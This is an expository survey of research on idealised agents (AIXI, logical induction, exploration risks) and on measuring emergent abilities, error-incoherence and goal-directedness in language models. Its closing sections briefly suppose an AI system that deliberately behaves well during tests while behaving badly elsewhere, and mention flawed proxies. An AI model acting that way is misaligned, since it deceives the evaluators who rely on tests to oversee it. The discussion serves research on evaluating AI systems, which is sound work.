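Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's argument is invalid if Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. With finitely many combinations to choose from, one of them is best, and it must include every piece that is always better to take. With infinitely many, there may be no best combination, so Eve should take some large finite number of pieces.

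If Eve decides about one piece at a time, she can avoid disaster by *binding* herself in advance, for example to take the first million pieces and no more. An ordinary plan would fail, because after a million pieces the next one is still worth taking. The binding must be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that each choice has no effect on later ones, she must take every piece to be rational. They blame her loss on her inability to bind herself.

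Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defense. Meacham argues that excusing a decision rule for any disaster that binding would have prevented has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

Whoever is right about Eve's rationality, the puzzle needs infinitely many pieces. If God expelled her for taking more than 1,000, taking the 1,001st would clearly be a mistake. The planning-depth bound assumes discounted rewards, which also rule out the puzzle, because under discounting, policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same value.

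### An ideal that depends on the programming language

AIXI, the formal version of ideal pursuit that Hutter introduced in 2000, has a best policy, but the policy depends on an arbitrary choice. The weight it gives to each computable environment ν is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. The length of a program depends on the *universal Turing machine* that runs it, which is in effect a choice of programming language.

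AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps before each action. It keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their own future reward, and follows the one with the highest current estimate. The work grows very quickly with l, because there are about two million programs of up to 20 bits and two trillion of up to 40.

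For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little, because changing it adds only a constant to the maximum number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some small number ε, the paper constructs a machine that makes AIXI follow that policy. This machine assigns a high weight to an environment that looks normal while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it.

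Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1, and the policy predicts a sequence of bits but gets only one in three right. AIXI assigns the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 91%. The expected value of departing from the policy is therefore at most 0.091, even if departing would otherwise bring the maximum reward. Following the policy is worth about 0.33, so AIXI keeps following it, although random guessing would earn 0.5 on average. It never learns that this is a mistake, because both environments produce the same observations until it departs. AIXI does succeed at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because later punishment then doesn't affect its choice.

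The same method can make AIXI score close to the lowest possible value on a standard measure of intelligence defined with a different machine. On another version of the measure, doing nothing scores close to the highest possible value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another bad choice, the "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter consider their machines unnatural, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary programming languages lead to such behavior. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the machine can easily imitate an ordinary one doesn't help much, because the machine in the example needs only four extra bits to do so.

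This failure can occur even with finitely many environments. A Bayesian agent can keep playing the worse of two slot machines forever if it starts out sufficiently convinced that trying the other would be ruinous. More computation only helps it work out the consequences of this belief more accurately. Two agents with the same goal, the same observations and unlimited computation can therefore behave differently forever, so a description of how an ideal agent pursues a goal has to include its initial beliefs.

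### Exploration that never ends

An agent can overcome bad initial beliefs by exploring more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that is best for that environment.

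Exploration allows some agents to achieve *strong asymptotic optimality*, which means that in every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that if the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. In particular, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself.

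The agent can't rule out that an action which has always gone badly will one day go well, so it has to keep trying every action. Suppose one action is pressing a button that has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent survives 100 presses with probability 37% and 1,000 with probability 0.004%. If it never stops pressing the button, it will eventually be destroyed, even if it presses less and less often.

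The standard does not count this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best the agent could do from its current position. The gap to the ideal can therefore close because the ideal has become worse. For example, an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if every other policy would do equally badly there.

The agent is almost certain to be destroyed only if it has unlimited time. If it presses the button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has an 82% chance of surviving the first million steps. But an agent with limited time can still be destroyed the first time it presses the button, and the theorem doesn't show that any amount of exploration is safe.

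Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks. This is a more modest goal than optimality, since a cautious mentor may never find the best policy.

### When closer is worse

Even a unique and well-defined ideal can be a poor guide for an agent that can't reach it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome is unattainable, it may be better to violate the others too, which is known as the problem of *second best*. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, distinguishes between being close to the ideal's settings and being close to its value. When the settings interact, moving closer to the ideal's settings may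 not bring an agent closer to the ideal's value. For example, buying a full tank's worth of fuel doesn't help someone who has no car.

In the search for a bounded-optimal mail sorter, the ideal's slow procedure did worse than a cruder one at half speed.

Daoust also gives an example about beliefs, in which Anna has *credences*, or degrees of belief, in A, B and not-B. Her credences in B and not-B should add up to 1, and her credences in A and B should multiply to 0.5. Her error is the sum of the squared deviations from these two targets. She can hold only certain combinations of credences, but one of them (0.772 in A, 0.648 in B and 0.352 in not-B) has no error.

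Daoust then adds a second constraint that excludes this combination. The best remaining credences are 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, with an error of 0.0198. The last two, in B and not-B, add up to only 0.936. Anna could make them add up to 1, but her error would rise to 0.0245, so she does better by breaking a rule that the ideal obeys. Daoust chose the constraints to illustrate the mathematics, and the example is not evidence that people face them.

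Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that people who can't become fully coherent are still guaranteed to improve their accuracy by moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences, given a suitable measure of distance. One way of becoming more coherent both improves accuracy and reduces exposure to *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. These results don't show that every reduction in incoherence helps.

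Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* questions whether exposure to Dutch books measures what matters in practice. In one example, Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. If he sells a $1 bet on each side for $0.20, he collects $0.40 and has to pay out $1. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in each, but the correct ones are 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails.

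Joshua must also choose between two gambles. One pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, for a true average of 3.8. The other loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails, for a true average of 4.6. While his credences are incoherent, his choice depends on which one he consults, so the last column averages the two cases. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between his credences and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0.

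| Credences in heads and tails | Guaranteed loss on the two bets | Expected inaccuracy | Average payoff from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | $0.60 | 0.68 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 4.6 |

Moving to the nearest coherent credences eliminates the guaranteed loss and improves accuracy, but makes Joshua's choice worse. Moving toward the known odds instead reduces the loss and improves both accuracy and the choice. Konek therefore proposes measuring how well credences guide choices, and proves that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path toward coherence is guaranteed to improve credences on both measures.

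New evidence can also increase incoherence. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that standard Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on the data it happens to see.

The philosopher Schwarz argues that getting closer to the ideal is still better in one sense. If we describe outcomes only by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, then plausibly the best achievable outcome is also the closest to the ideal. This may be right, but it requires measuring distance by value, so it doesn't support copying the ideal's methods or rules, which is what designers usually do when they approximate an ideal. Since these examples involve only a few credences and a single coin, finite agents can face the same problem.

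### Beliefs that do converge

A limited reasoner can provably approach coherence in its beliefs about mathematics. A perfectly coherent reasoner must be certain of every provable statement, however hard the proof is to find. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, it must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that instead starts with uncertain beliefs about mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

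"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities that a program assigns to logical statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and traders can buy or sell shares at the current price. The program is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and has a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits.

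Suppose the program keeps giving 30% probability to statements that some far-off digit of π is 7. About one in ten of these statements is true, so a trader who sells a share in a new one each day makes 20 cents a day on average. To prevent unlimited profits, the price has to approach 10 cents, even though the program hasn't calculated the digits. (This assumes that no efficient method can predict them.)

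The same criterion makes the limiting probabilities coherent. Suppose one statement implies another, but the first costs 60 cents and the second 50. A trader can sell the first and buy the second, making 10 cents immediately. If the first turns out to be true, so does the second, and its payment covers what the trader owes. Such an opportunity can't stay open forever, so the limiting probability of the first statement is no higher than that of the second. Provable statements approach probability 1 and refutable ones approach 0. For statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, different logical inductors can reach different limits, so even here there isn't a single ideal.

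The criterion guarantees no useful rate of convergence because it allows a trader to make any finite profit. The market could lose 10 cents a day to a trader for a billion days, or $100 million in total, before correcting its prices, and the program would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm has poor convergence bounds and uses its resources inefficiently. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of the computation needed for particular tasks.

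The probability of each provable or refutable statement eventually stays above one half if the statement is provable and below one half if it is refutable. A better algorithm could reach that point faster on many problems, but no algorithm lets us compute, for every such statement, a day by which it will have done so. If we could compute that day, we could run the algorithm until then and use the probability to separate provable statements from refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for ordinary arithmetic.

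### Choosing without knowing every consequence

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choices. Its agent considers hypotheses that recommend actions and promise specific rewards. Roughly, the agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise.

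Suppose each day the agent can take 0.6 or bet on a new, far-off digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 6 or less, which happens 70% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Two hypotheses each combine a recommendation to bet with a predicted average payoff, which is 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Tests show that the first prediction is too high and support the second. If no efficient hypothesis does better, the agent ends up betting nearly every day and earns about 0.7 per day on average.

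An agent with unlimited computation would calculate each digit and bet only when it would win, earning 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The limited agent's score instead converges to the best that efficient methods can achieve, which is 0.18 lower. More days of experience won't close this gap, because closing it requires enough computation to predict the digits.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies such agents can converge to when they play against each other. Folk theorems usually allow many outcomes, so the players' goals and rationality may not determine how they end up behaving. Repeated testing is harmless when a failed bet loses one day's reward, but it is dangerous when a single test can destroy the agent, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out.

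## Measuring thresholds and the approach to single-goal behavior

Whether a system seems to cross a threshold depends partly on how researchers score it. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 50 | Chance of completing the task | Longest task completed at least half the time |
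|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% | 692 steps |

The error rate per step falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next, while the success rate rises from almost zero to nearly 100% across the rows. Testing too few tasks or too few accuracies makes this rise look even sharper. Someone who tried 100 tasks at the lowest accuracy would see no successes about 60% of the time. Adding tests at accuracies of 0.95 and 0.98 would give success rates of 8% and 36%, which fill in much of the gap.

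The last column shows why small gains per step can matter a lot. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument about language models, but it also finds that their accuracy per step changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes.

### Are emergent abilities an artifact?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a prominent example. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so skill at arithmetic isn't an explicit part of their training goal.

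Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come mostly from the choice of metric. Their model works like the 50-step calculation, with the digits of an answer in place of the steps. If the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting every digit right can stay near zero and then rise sharply.

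"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger, but the jump disappeared when the same outputs were scored by the number of digits that needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

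Multiple-choice scores can create a jump in another way, because they give full credit when the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score goes from 0 to 1, while the squared error of that probability only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under multiple-choice scoring or exact matching of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice scoring with squared error for the LaMDA models, and the jumps disappeared.

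### Jumps that survive a change of metric

One reply is that some tasks are all-or-nothing. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and one wrong character makes a password fail. For such tasks the success rate is the right measure, and a jump in it matters to anyone who relies on the system, even if nothing inside the system changed abruptly. A smooth metric, such as the number of wrong digits, can also mislead. If the right sum is 6,912, an answer of 7,912 has one wrong digit but is off by 1,000, while 6,899 has three wrong digits and is off by 13.

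The statistics behind the BIG-Bench analysis are also open to question. Part of it used an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the median change between neighboring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, where it finds that changing the metric doesn't remove the discontinuity.

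Other researchers have found thresholds using continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions throughout their training. Performance began to improve only once a model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy, squared error or the probability of the right answer. This is good evidence that improvement starts at a definite point, but the improvement can still be gradual after that.

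Whether a model has an ability can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions. On addition problems longer than those in training, the copies' scores fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric. If 20% of small models and 60% of large ones learn a skill, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing the skill "emerge" with size and an 8% chance of seeing it vanish. The average over many copies of each size would show a moderate rise.

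Some changes inside models also look abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time during training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. According to the review, it is still an open question which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

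### Wrong aims and inconsistent errors

A different kind of threshold would be a point where a system starts acting like an optimizer of one goal. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that more intelligent systems will do this. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the assumed property "supercoherence" and doubted that it comes with intelligence, since people are intelligent but often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

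Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the errors of language models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

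For coding tasks, they applied this to the tests that a program has to pass. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Here are three imaginary systems facing ten tests:

| System | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
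| Fails each test 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The third system pursues the goal most consistently but has the highest error-incoherence. The measure describes what kind of errors a system makes, not how often it makes them or how closely its overall behavior follows one goal.

### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In all the main sets of tasks, variance made up a larger share of the models' errors on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

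Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

This still doesn't show that more reasoning causes scattered errors, because the model chose how long to reason. Suppose a model answers a four-option question, whose correct answer is A, from memory in half of its attempts. In these short attempts, it is right half the time and otherwise always picks B. In the other attempts, its memory fails and it reasons at length. It is again right half the time, but its wrong answers are spread evenly over B, C and D. Measured with squared error, error-incoherence is 50% for the short attempts and 67% for the long ones.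 The failed memory caused both the long reasoning and the scattered answers, and forcing the model to continue a short attempt wouldn't make its memory fail.

Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem when they raised the reasoning budget through the developers' settings. Accuracy on the science questions improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes. So the paper's best-known result, that errors become less consistent with longer reasoning, doesn't describe the effect of a larger optimization budget.

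Averaging several answers had the clearest effect. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If bias² and variance both start at 0.1, averaging 32 answers cuts error-incoherence from 50% to 3%. As E grows, the behavior settles on the model's average answer, which may be wrong. An agent also can't average irreversible actions.

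### Larger models

As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. The calculation for coding tests suggests that a larger model may sometimes get hard questions right that a smaller one always got wrong, which raises variance's share of the error. On easy questions, the larger model's few remaining errors may be ones it makes every time.

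Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer moves a point in steps of fixed length toward the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl that is 50 times as curved in some directions as in others. The networks had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step from the current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom on average, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right target faster than they learn to reach it reliably.

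This experiment is unusual in having a known ideal, but it is only loosely connected to the others. The networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance comes from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem. Training also rewarded the networks for imitating single steps accurately, not for reaching the bottom.

### The dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI*

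*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the paper measures. A nearly perfect system with a tiny bias and a slightly larger, but still tiny, variance would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that the results tend to show less incoherence in larger models. For the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The essay adds that the small networks in the optimizer experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is a poor model of an AI that pursues the wrong goal.

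Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to say that the measure concerns only the makeup of errors. The revised summary calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper's main argument, which is that developers work to reduce total error, not to change its makeup, so the makeup of a very capable system's remaining errors is worth studying. If those errors are mostly variance, unintended behavior is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

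On model size, Sohl-Dickstein points out that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two were the survey of opinions and the tiny imitation networks, while the results for actual language models were mixed. The language models seem the most relevant, so the critic has the stronger argument on this point.

A more basic limitation is that all the main tasks had well-specified goals. Hägele and colleagues note that if the training goal itself is wrong, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve, because only the other errors shrink. Their results therefore offer no reassurance about flawed proxies. A system that deliberately behaved well during tests would also show little bias in them, even if it behaved badly elsewhere.

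### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Errors are only part of behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how well a goal predicts everything a system does. For a given goal, they consider the same kind of policy as in a quantal response equilibrium, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × expected payoff). They find the β that best predicts the system's actions, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

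MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)].

Here π_β(action) is the probability that the formula gives to the action the system took, and E averages over the system's behavior. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. (For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the terms for each one and takes later choices into account.)

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, and MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

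In the three-action system, where A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2, the measure gives a score of ln 3, or 1.10, for always taking C. Always taking B scores 0, because its average payoff is the same as for random choice and no β predicts it better than guessing. Always taking A also scores 1.10, because reliably getting the worst outcome is as predictable from the goal as reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. With that change, a system that moves from A to B to C during training would go from −1.10 to 0 to 1.10. During its long plateau on B, it would look as if the payoff had no effect on its behavior.

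In a small simulated world with a cliff, MEG fell as the researchers made an agent's actions more random. It also fell for optimal agents when the researchers enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. MEG depends heavily on which possible goals are considered, and any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks maximally goal-directed if those goals can refer to its own actions. The method requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

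Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score with the same abilities − random score).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure the blocks' heights any number of times with a noisy instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 cm. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm, but takes only a few measurements and averages 16 cm, its GD is 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and also averages 16 cm, but can't do any better, has a GD of 1.

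Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. Most of the eight models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The ranking of models was similar across tasks, but goal-directedness wasn't strongly related to ability, which is some evidence against the idea that the two rise together. The method assumes that models try harder on subtasks than on whole tasks, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might stop measuring for that reason.

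Comparing a model's actions with a known optimum can reveal influences other than its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids where they could calculate the best route. Its accuracy fell on larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

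The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity and found that its actions broadly fitted that map. A wrong turn can therefore come from a mistaken belief about the grid rather than a different goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That worry is most serious when the goal is unknown. If researchers specify the goal in advance, they can at least measure how well a system achieves it, whatever they conclude about its motives.

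### Designing a test for a threshold

A good test keeps the goal fixed, changes only the budget, uses several metrics and compares the system with a known ideal. Chess endgames allow such a test because a tablebase gives the correct result of every position. Researchers could keep one program's network unchanged and increase the number of positions it examines from one to about a million in 20 doublings. At each budget, they would record how often its move preserves the best possible result, how much probability it gives to such moves, and how often it shows some trait, such as sacrificing a piece.

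If only the first measure jumps, the cause is probably the scoring. If all of them jump at the same budget, and the jump remains when researchers test more budgets near it, the behavior has probably changed in kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks for claims of emergence, including testing different subsets of the problems, trying different prompts and gathering evidence about the mechanism. Repeating the test with networks trained from different random starts would show whether the threshold comes from the method or from one network's random start.

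Most existing studies lack at least one of these elements. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops under flawed proxies, but they were comparing separately trained networks. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap at only four checkpoints. *The Hot Mess of AI* comes closer because it tests the same model on the same questions, with known answers, at every reasoning budget. But the OpenAI models had only three settings, and the developers don't publish how the settings work.

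Showing a clean threshold takes stronger evidence than showing a jump, because the system has to match the ideal on every problem in the class and at every larger budget. If a program makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen positions, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 positions, that limit is one mistake in 1,000. For a small endgame, researchers could instead check every position at each budget they test, but mistakes could still reappear at a larger, untested budget.
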